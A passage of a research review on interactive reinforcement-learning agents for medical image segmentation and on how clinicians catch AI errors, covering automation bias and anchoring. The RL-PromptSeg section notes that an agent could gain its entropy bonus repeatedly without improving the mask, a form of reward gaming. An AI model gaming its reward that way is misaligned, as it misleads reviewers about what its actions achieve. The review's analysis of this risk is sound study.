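| 25 | 0.885 | 0.808 | 0.728 |

Without informative clicks, the agents still raised the mask's score by 0.036, about a third of their gain with good clicks. The rest of that gain depended on someone finding the errors. Random clicks made the mask worse in every round and left it 0.044 below its starting score. Every click in training had marked an error or a spot very close to one, so the agents weren't trained to ignore misplaced ones. Clinicians don't click at random, so this is an extreme test, but it shows that the system can't protect a good mask from bad corrections.

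The benefit of reinforcement learning also depended on the number of rounds of corrections. After the first round of five clicks, DeepIGeoS, a conventional network that accepts clicks, scored 0.856 and IteR-MRL scored 0.844, so a clinician with time for only one round would have done better with DeepIGeoS. IteR-MRL overtook it in the second round. DeepIGeoS hardly improved with more clicks, reaching 0.858 after 25.

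Ma, Xu and colleagues (2020) extended the design in *Boundary-aware Supervoxel-level Iteratively Refined Interactive 3D Image Segmentation*. Their system, BS-IRIS, applies each click to a supervoxel, a patch of similar neighbouring voxels, so the click's exact position matters less. When simulated clicks missed their targets by up to 7 voxels in each direction, the average Dice score fell only from 0.908 to 0.897, compared with a fall from 0.895 to 0.865 when clicks applied to single points. But random clicks gave a lower score (0.842) than no clicks (0.855).

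### Corrections that the agent misreads

An agent can also respond badly to a good correction. In *Interactive Medical Image Segmentation with Self-Adaptive Confidence Calibration*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) call this interactive misunderstanding and say it occurs when a voxel's probability moves away from the correct label between two consecutive rounds. A tumour voxel that drops from 0.8 to 0.7 counts as a misunderstanding, even though it stays in the mask and the clinician sees no change. After three more such drops, the voxel would be at 0.4 and outside the mask.

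The definition covers every voxel, whether or not anyone clicked near it, so it also counts wrong moves unrelated to how the agent interpreted the correction. Because it requires the correct label, software can count misunderstandings only on scans that an expert has annotated.

Li and colleagues' system, MECCA, uses the same actions as IteR-MRL and adds a second network, called the confidence network. For a new patient, this network estimates the probability that each voxel's move is in the right direction. It trains on every move together with its opposite. One of the two must be right and the other wrong, so the training data contain equal numbers of good and bad examples even when the agents make few mistakes.

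The confidence c also changes the reward during training:

reward = Σ 0.8 · (2 − c) · gain

The gain is the fall in a voxel's cross-entropy, and the sum runs over all voxels. A move with a confidence of 1 has a weight of 0.8, while one with a confidence of 0 has a weight of 1.6. A wrong move to which the confidence network assigns low confidence is therefore penalised up to twice as heavily as one with high confidence. Li and colleagues found that confidence was lowest along the edges of tumours, so training puts more weight on these areas.

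MECCA also suggests where to click next. It divides the scan into supervoxels, averages the confidence within each and highlights five regions where confidence is low. The clinician can look for errors there first instead of searching through every slice.

With 45 simulated clicks on brain tumours, MECCA reached an average Dice score of 0.903, compared with 0.889 for IteR-MRL and 0.897 for BS-IRIS. Its score fell from 0.896 to 0.891 in the fourth round, so the system was still making some harmful changes. Corrections helped most on difficult scans. The worst case improved from 0.415 after the first round to 0.794 after the fifth, while the best case improved only from 0.941 to 0.963. Li and colleagues had made the task easier by cropping all these scans to a box around the expert's outline, with a small margin. In a hospital, someone would first have to supply that box.

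Li and colleagues also asked oncologists to use the systems on an interactive platform. The reported times for all five rounds add up to 74 seconds for MECCA and between 116 and 141 seconds for the other four systems. The paper doesn't state how many oncologists or scans were included. In a separate test, the suggestions alone raised the Dice score only from 0.8654 to 0.8656, so their benefit seems to be speed. They could also do harm through automation bias, which the timing test did not measure. A clinician who checks only the highlighted regions may miss an error that the confidence network rated as safe.

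An agent can also advise the clinician on which type of correction to make. *Temporally-Extended Prompts Optimization for SAM in Interactive Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) describes an agent that recommends which form of prompt the doctor should give next. The doctor gives a prompt of that form to SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, which updates the mask. The agent never changes the mask itself, so a poor recommendation is easier to recover from than a poor edit.

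### One click, then the agent takes over

In RL-PromptSeg, the clinician clicks on one voxel inside a suspected prostate tumour, and a region-growing program builds a mask outwards from this seed. The program adds a nearby voxel if the brightness around it is fairly uniform and a separate network labels it with high confidence. The entropy of the network's prediction must be below 0.1, which means a probability of cancer below about 0.02 or above about 0.98. The program can therefore add an even patch of clearly healthy tissue as readily as clear tumour, so the result depends heavily on where the growth starts.

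The agent's job is to find a better seed. It observes three types of MRI image and the current mask, then picks a new voxel, and the program grows a new mask from there. The reward for each step is:

reward = L_before − L_after + 0.8 · (mean entropy inside the new mask)

L is the loss based on the Dice score, so the first part measures how much the mask improves. The second part is a bonus for covering areas where the separate network's predictions are uncertain. The researchers added this bonus so that the agent would explore each patient's scan instead of producing a mask that suits the average patient in the training data.

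The growth rule keeps the bonus small. In a large mask, nearly all voxels have an entropy below 0.1, so the bonus can't be much above 0.08 per step. Removing the bonus still lowered the average Dice score from 0.526 to 0.425, and raising its weight from 0.8 to 1 lowered the score to 0.472. Unlike the improvements in loss, these bonuses do not cancel out over a run, so an agent could collect them repeatedly by moving between uncertain areas. A reviewer therefore can't assume that every recorded move was an attempt to improve the mask.

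The researchers compared RL-PromptSeg with a second human reader, who had three years' experience, on 114 scans from the public PROMIS dataset. RL-PromptSeg scored 0.526, the reader 0.538, and the best fully automatic network 0.427. The difference between RL-PromptSeg and the reader was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but this does not show that the two perform equally well. To show that, the researchers would have had to choose in advance the largest difference that is clinically harmless, then show that the true difference is smaller. The reader's score is itself low, which reflects how much readers disagree about the outline of prostate cancer.

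The agent also had help that the researchers don't report giving to the second reader. In the accuracy tests, software picked the agent's starting point at random from inside the expert's outline of the tumour. When the starting point was up to 10 mm outside the tumour, the score fell to 0.473, compared with 0.456 for a version with no starting point from a user. A click just outside the tumour therefore lost most of its benefit.

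For scans without annotated cancer, the software placed the starting point somewhere in the prostate and counted the scan as negative if the final mask was tiny. The specificity was 0.48, so about half of these scans produced a mask large enough to count as a lesion. Human readers in the original PROMIS study had a similar specificity of 0.45. Even so, a clinician who clicks on a harmless spot and gets a plausible outline should not treat the outline as a second opinion that cancer is present.

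Choosing the click took an average of 131 seconds over 10 cases, compared with 1,093 seconds for a full manual outline. This is about 8 times faster, although the paper describes it as a tenfold reduction. The 131 seconds cover only choosing the click, so a clinician who checked the outline and disagreed with part of it would need more time.

The clinician's click influences the final mask, but the mask doesn't have to contain the clicked voxel. When the agent picks its first new seed, the mask grown from that seed replaces the one grown from the click. The agent's input consists of the images and the current mask, so from then on nothing in the input marks where the clinician clicked.

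This freedom probably helps the system tolerate imprecise clicks. The Dice score had a standard deviation of only 0.028 across different starting points inside the tumour. But if a scan shows two suspicious areas and the clinician clicks on the smaller one, the design doesn't stop the agent from moving to the larger one. Software could easily check whether the final mask contains the clicked voxel and warn the clinician if it doesn't. The researchers leave it to future studies with several operators to determine how well the result matches each user's intent.

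### Hints, constraints and undo

IteR-MRL, BS-IRIS and MECCA also treat clicks as soft hints, which the network can ignore. According to Li and colleagues, DeepIGeoS instead uses a hard constraint, which forces the result to agree with the clinician's input. Corrections then stay in place, whereas Ma and colleagues point out that in many systems an error can disappear after a click and return in a later round, so the clinician has to keep rechecking areas that were already right.

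A hard constraint on only the clicked voxels would achieve very little, because IteR-MRL's 25 clicks cover less than 0.03% of the 90,750 voxels in its scans. The software would still have to determine how far to spread each correction. A hard constraint also preserves the clinician's mistakes. It would suit an edge that a radiotherapy planner has carefully redrawn beside the optic nerve, but a quick click near a blurred boundary is better treated as a hint. An interface could offer both options by letting the clinician lock part of the outline.

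Clinicians also need a way to undo a correction. In IteR-MRL, the software has to save every voxel's probability before each round so that it can restore them. Deleting the click from the hint map would not be enough, because the probabilities would still carry its effect. Reversing the agents' actions would not always work either, because the software caps probabilities at 1. If an action adds 0.4 to a voxel at 0.8, the result is capped at 1, and subtracting 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.8.

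Undoing a correction is harder when the system also retrains itself on corrections. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, argues that such updates should above all be reversible, because one based on a mistaken correction can affect much more than the edited region. Zhu also proposes that software should ask for a correction only if it could fix the problem. This depends on the correctable set, meaning every mask the system could still reach with the permitted changes and the clinician's remaining time. If IteR-MRL has one round left and a tumour voxel is at 0.05, no click can bring that voxel into the mask, so the software should hand over the case rather than waste the clinician's time by asking for one. The paper describes a pilot experiment to test the idea but doesn't report any results.

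### Approval before a change takes effect

In nnInteractive, a program that recalculates the whole three-dimensional mask after each click, a local correction can damage a distant part of the mask that was already right. *MISeg-Agent* (2026) describes a system that previews the effects of proposed corrections and changes the mask only after a person approves, so the clinician can spot such damage beforehand.

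MISeg-Agent averaged a Dice score of 0.943 over seven sets of CT scans. On one set of liver scans, it scored 0.972 and the best competitor scored 0.973. These scores don't isolate the value of human approval, because the competing programs received the agent's proposed points without human filtering. The researchers also compared the system with direct human correction, using the same starting masks and number of points. Both methods required approval, so this comparison doesn't isolate its value either.

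With some hospital software, clinicians review the output only once, at the end. *State of the AI* describes an image viewer in which radiologists accept, rework or reject the output of four algorithms. Accepted results go to the hospital's image archive labeled as AI-produced, and imaging specialists correct results that need rework. A single review at the end takes less time than approving every change and works for any agent, including one that accepts no clicks, but it comes too late to redirect the search.

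### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated user is inexpensive and prompts every system in the same way, so it is useful for comparing designs. But it can always locate the largest error using the expert's mask, while a clinician has to find it without the mask.

Marinov, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Annotator Simulation*, measured the difference on whole-body PET scans, which show where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. Four annotators with medical backgrounds each placed 20 clicks on each of 10 scans, half to mark lesions and half background. Four others did the same on 6 scans. A quarter of the first group's clicks fell outside the reference labels. Some narrowly missed a blurred edge, and others marked bright areas not labeled as lesions in the reference. The reference may have been wrong in some of these cases.

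The researchers then ran a standard simulated user, which clicks in the centre of the largest error, on the same scans. Its Dice scores differed from those of the real annotators by 0.087 on average in the first study and 0.085 in the second. Marinov and colleagues reduced the difference to 0.036 and 0.037 with a simulated user that disagreed with the reference in about a quarter of its clicks.

For comparison, IteR-MRL's lead over DeepIGeoS after 25 simulated clicks was only 0.027. The PET study used a conventional network and a different type of lesion, so its figures do not transfer directly to IteR-MRL. But the difference between real and simulated users is large enough that a test with clinicians might rank the systems differently. IteR-MRL's simulation placed clicks up to 3 voxels off target in each direction, but it did not include errors in which a user mistakes healthy tissue for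 a lesion.

Researchers still use this method. *MEOW* (2026), a paper on interactive segmentation, has a virtual user that uses the expert's mask to find wrongly labelled voxels. It picks 32 random positions among them and clicks on the one farthest from the edge of the error.

The gap can be smaller on easier tasks. For *Prompting with the human-touch* (2026), Magg, ter Wee and colleagues asked 20 medical students to mark bones and implants on CT slices with boxes and centre points. After practising with written feedback, the students placed their points a median of 1.5 mm from the ideal position. Compared with ideal prompts, theirs lowered the average Dice score by 0.021 for models that process single slices and by 0.011 for three-dimensional models. These models segment in one pass, and the students never saw or corrected the masks. The study therefore measures how precisely people place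 prompts, which is an easier task than finding errors in a finished mask. *On The Robustness of Foundational 3D Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026), which used artificial errors, also reports that such models depend heavily on prompt quality.

Studies in which clinicians work on the mask itself tend to be small or to make the task easier. *nnInteractive* (2025) reports a test in which one radiologist outlined 12 tumours with the nnInteractive program, and compares the results with outlines by two other experts. Zhu discusses a study of another program, ScribblePrompt, in which 16 imaging researchers could see the correct mask while they worked. Zhu points out that this measures how efficiently people can reproduce a known outline, not how well they judge where a boundary lies.

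In *Synergistic Vision-Language Reinforcement Enables Scalable On-Demand Analysis across Diverse Clinical Tasks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025), junior and senior doctors corrected tumour outlines. In three individual cases shown as examples, the corrections raised the Dice score from 0.775 to 0.974 for a liver cancer, from 0.718 to 0.958 for a tumour of the hearing nerve and from 0.841 to 0.933 for a prostate cancer. Despite the paper's title, the system does not use reinforcement learning.

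No comparable study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have had clinicians correct a reinforcement-learning agent's masks. The closest is a 2021 test in which oncologists timed MECCA. Wu and colleagues' prostate agent works with a simulated radiologist, and they leave tests with real radiologists to future research.

### Training on clinicians' feedback

Clinician feedback used for training changes the agent's policy for later patients, whereas a correction alone repairs only one patient's mask. Training feedback could also replace the outlines that most rewards depend on. *Beyond Manual Annotation* (Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that learns only from an expert's judgment of whether each new mask is better or worse than the last.

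The agent observes the image and the current mask, then clicks on one pixel. The software extends the click's label to all similar-looking areas and produces a new mask, which replaces the old one only if the expert prefers it. The agent receives a reward of +1 if the new mask is kept and −1 otherwise. Training makes rewarded clicks more likely. After each round, a separate segmentation network also learns from the resulting masks.

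In the experiments, a program gave the feedback instead of an expert. It compared each mask with an expert's annotation and answered "better" whenever the Dice score rose, even if the improvement was too small for a person to see. Zhang acknowledges that real experts judge more subjectively and give priority to clinical relevance. Since the Dice score ignores where the errors are, the program could rate a mask as better when a surgeon would consider it worse.

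The method also needs a lot of feedback. Each image received five clicks in each of five rounds, or 25 judgements, which comes to 19,500 for the 780 breast ultrasound images. At 5 seconds per judgement, an expert would need about 27 hours, or just over two minutes per image, which might be enough to outline a simple lesion by hand. The method would save expert time only if it worked with far fewer judgements or if the trained network could then process many more images without help.

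According to *Decoding large language models for radiology*, the amount of feedback required from radiologists has also hindered the use of reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models so far. Researchers can avoid this work by simulating the preferences too. In *Enhancing SAM with Efficient Prompting and Preference Optimization* (2025), a virtual annotator uses the expert's mask to rank several candidate masks, and a segmentation model trains on those rankings.

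MECCA can learn from scans that have clicks but no expert outline. Its confidence network estimates how likely it is that an agent moved a voxel's probability in the right direction. If the estimate is very high, the software uses that direction as the correct label, and if it is very low, the software uses the opposite label. With full outlines for an eighth of the training scans, the average Dice score was 0.871, compared with 0.903 when all the scans had outlines. The clicks were again simulated, and if the network made a confident mistake, the software would train on a wrong label.

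Radiologists seem to want to give more specific feedback than "better" or "worse". In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they called a feedback function a "must-have". They wanted to mark where an error was and add a short comment, especially when software kept mistaking harmless features such as nipple shadows for disease. A marked location would also help an agent more than a verdict on the whole mask, because the agent would not have to work out which part was wrong.

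Some recent work trains on people's corrections. The October 2026 review *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* lists XpertLoop as a direct study of correction, retraining and expert time. The review also distinguishes annotation sequences that researchers construct from those they observe people produce. The example runs used to train MedSAM-Agent were constructed.

An agent that learns from real feedback would also apply one radiologist's habits, such as drawing wide margins, to colleagues' patients. Zhu proposes that a system should apply a correction from one case to others only if different readers would make the same correction.

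## How well clinicians catch the errors of imaging AI

Designs that put a clinician in the loop work only if the clinician notices the agent's mistakes. One threat is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments with radiologists and radiotherapy doctors. Nearly all of these experiments used systems that produce a result in one pass, so applying their results to agents is an inference.

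Such experiments are also rare compared with the number of products on the market. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, cite a review of 717 radiology AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Only 56 (8%) had documented testing with a human in the loop.

### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the best-known experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

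| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice and include no baseline without advice, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions that helped. Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), experience gave no protection when the suggestion wrongly downgraded a finding. Wrong downgrades are the more dangerous error because they can lead to a missed cancer.

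An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a product in clinical use. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a tool that was wrong so often, but they might be less alert to errors that occurred once in a hundred scans.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial product that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. When the radiologists used the software, they looked at its marks before the original images.

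The software's false alarms misled the least experienced group. These three readers were certain that the artery was normal in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely marked places without the software, but in only 7 with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI at these places rose from 9 to 21. The most experienced group gave the same number of "certainly normal" ratings with and without the software. The software also helped readers find real aneurysms.

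| Radiologists' experience | Aneurysms found without AI | Aneurysms found with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 69% | 100% | 81% | 66% |
| Moderate | 97% | 97% | 70% | 79% |
| Very experienced | 94% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| All | 88% | 97% | 79% | 79% |

For the inexperienced readers, the gain in detection was statistically significant and the loss of specificity was not. With three readers per group, however, only a large change could have reached significance. Missing an aneurysm is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary MRI, so a hospital might accept this trade-off. We can learn little from the experiment about aneurysms that the software misses, because the researchers chose the scans for the software's false alarms and correct detections. Many of the readers assumed that the software missed very little and were not worried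 about misses.

Two radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. They would then be acting on an error they had caught, which isn't automation bias.

AI support often improves average accuracy. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. With AI, the share of significant cancers they detected rose from 94.3% to 96.8%, and specificity rose from 46.7% to 50.1%. Such averages can include cases in which the AI misled a reader who would otherwise have been right.

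In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants diagnosed each X-ray image, then saw a heatmap and the AI's verdict, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those changes held elsewhere, AI feedback would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right on more than about 26% of images (4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8)). For students, who gained 13.0 points when the AI was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, the threshold is about 42%. These thresholds treat all errors as equally serious, and almost any product would exceed them. The students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but their accuracy on images that showed disease fell by 3.4 points.

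Clinicians may change a reading because the AI points out something they missed or because they defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their first reading of a mammogram. When they changed the category, some said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

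### Doctors who edit an automatic contour

A clinician who edits a contour, unlike one who accepts or rejects a diagnosis, can notice an error and move the line in the right direction but stop too early. Psychologists call this anchoring, because the starting value biases the final one towards it.

*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) measured this in bladder cancer treatment. The bladder changes shape between scans, so software transfers the outline of the treatment target from one scan to the next and a physician corrects it. Thirteen physicians corrected outlines on scans from 10 treatment sessions. Each saw every scan three times over several weeks, each time with an outline from a different method. Two methods bent the outline to fit the new scan, and one copied it without bending it. The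 physicians didn't know which method had produced the outline they were correcting.

The researchers then examined 13 small segments of the outline where the two bending methods disagreed by more than 5 mm. To find the true position of each segment, they copied it from the first scan and lined it up with a nearby landmark, such as the edge of a bone. This gave 169 comparisons, one for each physician on each segment.

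In 151 of them (89%), the outline that started out worse was still worse after correction. On average, about 70% of the original error remained, so a segment that was 10 mm off would still be about 7 mm off. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective left all of it. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left about 12 or 13 percentage points less than those with under two years.

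The physicians seem to have noticed some of the errors, because they made larger corrections to the worse outline in 119 of the 169 comparisons. Guberina and colleagues attribute the remaining error to automation bias. Another possible cause is that the boundary was hard to see, since the scans were low-quality cone-beam CTs and the target includes tissue around the tumour that has no visible edge. A physician who can't tell where the boundary is may reasonably leave the outline alone. The study can't separate the two explanations because nobody drew the outlines from scratch.

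*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) did include outlines drawn from scratch. Two oncologists with more than 10 years' experience outlined the prostate by hand and, after a two-month break, edited outlines from a commercial program. A panel of three experts supplied the reference outlines. The table gives the average Dice score against that reference for 25 patients.

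| Prostate outline | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| Program's outline, unedited | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Program's outline, edited | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Both oncologists improved the program's outline, but the results were still less accurate than the outlines they had drawn by hand. Their agreement rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the program. A hospital that measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the program had improved the outlines, because the oncologists agreed partly by sharing the program's errors. The program did not reduce accuracy for the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clear edges.

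Arjmandi and colleagues point out that the oncologists may have consciously judged the edited outlines good enough. They recommend interviewing doctors after editing, which could show whether the doctors noticed the remaining errors.

Other studies have found no sign of harm. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* (2022), four oncologists judged whether hand-drawn pelvic outlines and edited ones were acceptable. They accepted only the edited outline in 8 of 96 cases and only the hand-drawn one in 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, acceptability is a coarse measure, because an oncologist can accept an edited outline that is less accurate than one drawn by hand.

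*Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (2025) followed a program in routine use. The amount of editing fell over about the first two months, and then about 40% of outlines went through unchanged. This could be growing complacency, but the users said they had standardised their practice and learned to make only the edits that could affect treatment.

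### Explanations and wrong advice

An explanation might help a clinician catch a system's error by showing that the reasoning behind it was weak, but the evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

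*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a randomised experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by about 9 to 11 percentage points when they were shown predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding explanations did not reduce the drop.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) found that explanations improved the accuracy of physicians who don't specialise in reading chest X-rays when the advice was correct. A trainee who receives a correct mark on an X-ray and a reason for it may be able to verify the mark and perhaps learn from it. The scoping review also mentions two studies in which an explanation of incorrect advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust in the system.

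Many studies measure trust instead of accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven imaging studies. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations with users and found that explanations generally raised trust and confidence but often also increased mental effort. A trust questionnaire can't show whether this added trust helps clinicians, because it can lead them to accept bad advice as well as good advice they would otherwise have rejected.

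### Doctors and a reinforcement-learning policy

Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is more relevant to agents because it involves reinforcement learning, although it does not use medical images. Doctors treat sepsis partly with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they disagree about the best doses.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, had 86 intensive-care doctors each choose doses for 16 patients on a computer. For some patients, the doctors saw a suggestion from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning policy trained on the records of 17,083 patients. For others, they also saw which patient measurements had contributed most to the suggestion.

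The suggestion alone shifted the average fluid dose by 90 ml per hour relative to doctors who saw none. With the explanation, the shift was 85 ml per hour. The explanation therefore had no measurable additional influence, and several doctors commented that the measurements it listed made no physiological sense. Since nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, the experiment measures how much the policy influenced doctors, not whether they caught its mistakes.

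Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how well doctors catch an AI's errors. They put 38 doctors in a simulated intensive-care ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and working monitors. Each doctor treated six patients, choosing a dose for each before seeing the AI's recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe (extreme overdoses or underdoses). The researchers had invented all the recommendations but modelled the explanations on real reinforcement-learning systems. One of the four explanations described in words how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than those of the alternatives.

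The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure also counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion.

These doctors did far better than the radiologists in the mammography experiment. They may have been helped by the size of the errors, by having already chosen a dose, or by the warning that nobody had tested the tool prospectively. Their experiment can't show which of these mattered, because every doctor worked under the same conditions.

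If unsafe advice were rare, most of the recommendations vetoed by a clinician with these rates would be safe. If 10 in 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, the clinician would veto about 8 of those and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Vetoing safe advice would not necessarily harm patients, since the clinician's own dose may be just as good, but it would remove much of the tool's benefit.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where the nineteen doctors with working eye-tracking glasses looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of this difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference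 was real. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors did not look at the chart or the monitor for longer when the advice was unsafe. The doctors seem to have recognised an extreme dose by comparing it with what they already thought, without investigating how the AI had arrived at it.

The doctors nevertheless rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. Their ratings of each explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at it, so asking clinicians whether an explanation is useful is a poor way to find out whether they use it.

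### What a sequence of steps could change

Each intermediate result from an imaging agent gives the clinician another chance to notice an error. If a mistake is visible at three steps and the clinician has a 30% chance of spotting it each time, the chance of spotting it at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This assumes the three chances are independent, which is optimistic because a person who misreads the anatomy at one step will probably misread it at the next. A run of sensible early steps might also make the clinician less vigilant, much as Dratsch and colleagues used 10 correct suggestions to build trust before the wrong ones.

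More steps also mean more false alarms. If a clinician wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, about 40% of error-free ten-step runs will be interrupted at least once.

Repeated corrections might reduce anchoring. If a doctor removed 30% of the remaining error in each round, a 10 mm error would shrink to 7 mm, then 4.9 mm, then 3.4 mm. But the doctors in the bladder study had finished editing when the researchers measured the outlines, so many may have been satisfied with them. Showing them the same outlines again might change nothing. A second round is more likely to help if the agent's next action gives the doctor something new, such as an outline that now clearly doesn't match a neighbouring slice.

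An early mistake followed by competent work is the greater danger. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested such a case in automated radiotherapy planning. A user enters the prescribed dose and the width of the safety margin around the target, and software then draws the contours and designs the treatment. The researchers generated plans for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both for five of them. Five medical physicists then reviewed the plans.

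The plans with wrong margins looked good because the software had optimised them for the wrong target, and they met every required dose goal for that target. When the researchers measured the same plans against the correct target, the median dose that reached at least 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy. Two physicists never commented on the margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct margins. The physicists caught most of the wrong prescriptions, which they could check against a number on the page.

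A person made the mistakes in this study, and the software was not a reinforcement-learning agent. But an agent that picks the wrong vertebra at a coarse scale and then aligns it to within a millimetre would produce the same kind of result.

A record of the steps would help here if someone knew what to look for. In the planning study, the physicists worked without the form that contained the entered margin. With it, they could have checked the margin against the protocol in seconds. For a spine agent, software could record which vertebra the coarse search selected and prompt the clinician to confirm the choice, which is much easier than watching 300 moves.

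### Measures against over-reliance

The most direct protection is an independent first reading, in which the clinician reaches a conclusion before seeing the AI's. In the X-ray study, where participants committed to an answer first, wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points. The radiologists in the mammography experiment did far worse with wrong advice, but the two studies differ in their tasks, readers and type of advice, and no study seems to have directly compared the two reading orders. Clinicians can still be misled after reaching their own conclusion. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (2023) cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases.

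*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a routine breast screening programme in which two radiologists finished their readings before the AI's result counted. If they saw no reason to recall a woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, a further reader decided. This extra check found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. It saves no reading time, because both radiologists still read every examination. In another design, the AI replaces the second radiologist whenever it agrees with the first. A simulation on more than 280,000 examinations suggests that this could remove up to 87% of second readings, but those examinations would then lose a second person who might have caught an error that the first reader and the AI shared.

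How long it takes clinicians to record their own answer before seeing the AI's depends on the task. Kim and colleagues' radiologists took an average of 136 seconds per scan with the AI's marks and 179 seconds without. If they read each scan unaided first, they would lose the 43-second saving, or about 72 minutes per 100 scans, and would then need more time to check the marks. Marking a landmark before seeing the agent's answer takes one click. Outlining a tumour first would cancel the time saved by using the software, since a full manual outline took about 18 minutes in the RL-PromptSeg study. A clinician could instead mark a few points on the boundary before the software shows its mask, and the software could then measure how far the mask lies from them. This compromise seems to be untested.

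A second opinion is also less independent if both doctors edit the same starting contour. Guberina and colleagues combined the corrected outlines of all 13 physicians into a consensus, and about 62% of the original error remained. Averaging removes individual slips but not an error that everyone carried over from the starting outline. To give an independent opinion, a second doctor would have to start from an unmarked scan or a different program's contour, which takes longer. In the sepsis simulation, unsafe advice prompted more doctors to ask for senior help, 57% compared with 40% before they saw any advice. This protects the patient only if a senior doctor is available.

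Labels and visual aids can fail completely. Court and colleagues added the label "NonStandardMargin" to the names of the wrongly drawn structures in half of their plans, but it made no difference. A reference outline with a known margin didn't help either. Afterwards, the participants proposed fixed default margins for each hospital, a warning when someone changes a margin, checklists and automatic verification. Because defaults and warnings act before the error enters the plan, the participants ranked them above better training. None of these proposals has been tested in this system.

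Radiotherapy teams can also treat a wider margin around the target to allow for errors that nobody corrects. In the bladder study, after the physicians' corrections, 23% of the test segments would still have received too little radiation with a 3 mm margin, and 8% with a 7 mm margin. The wider margin takes no extra time, but it exposes more healthy tissue to radiation.

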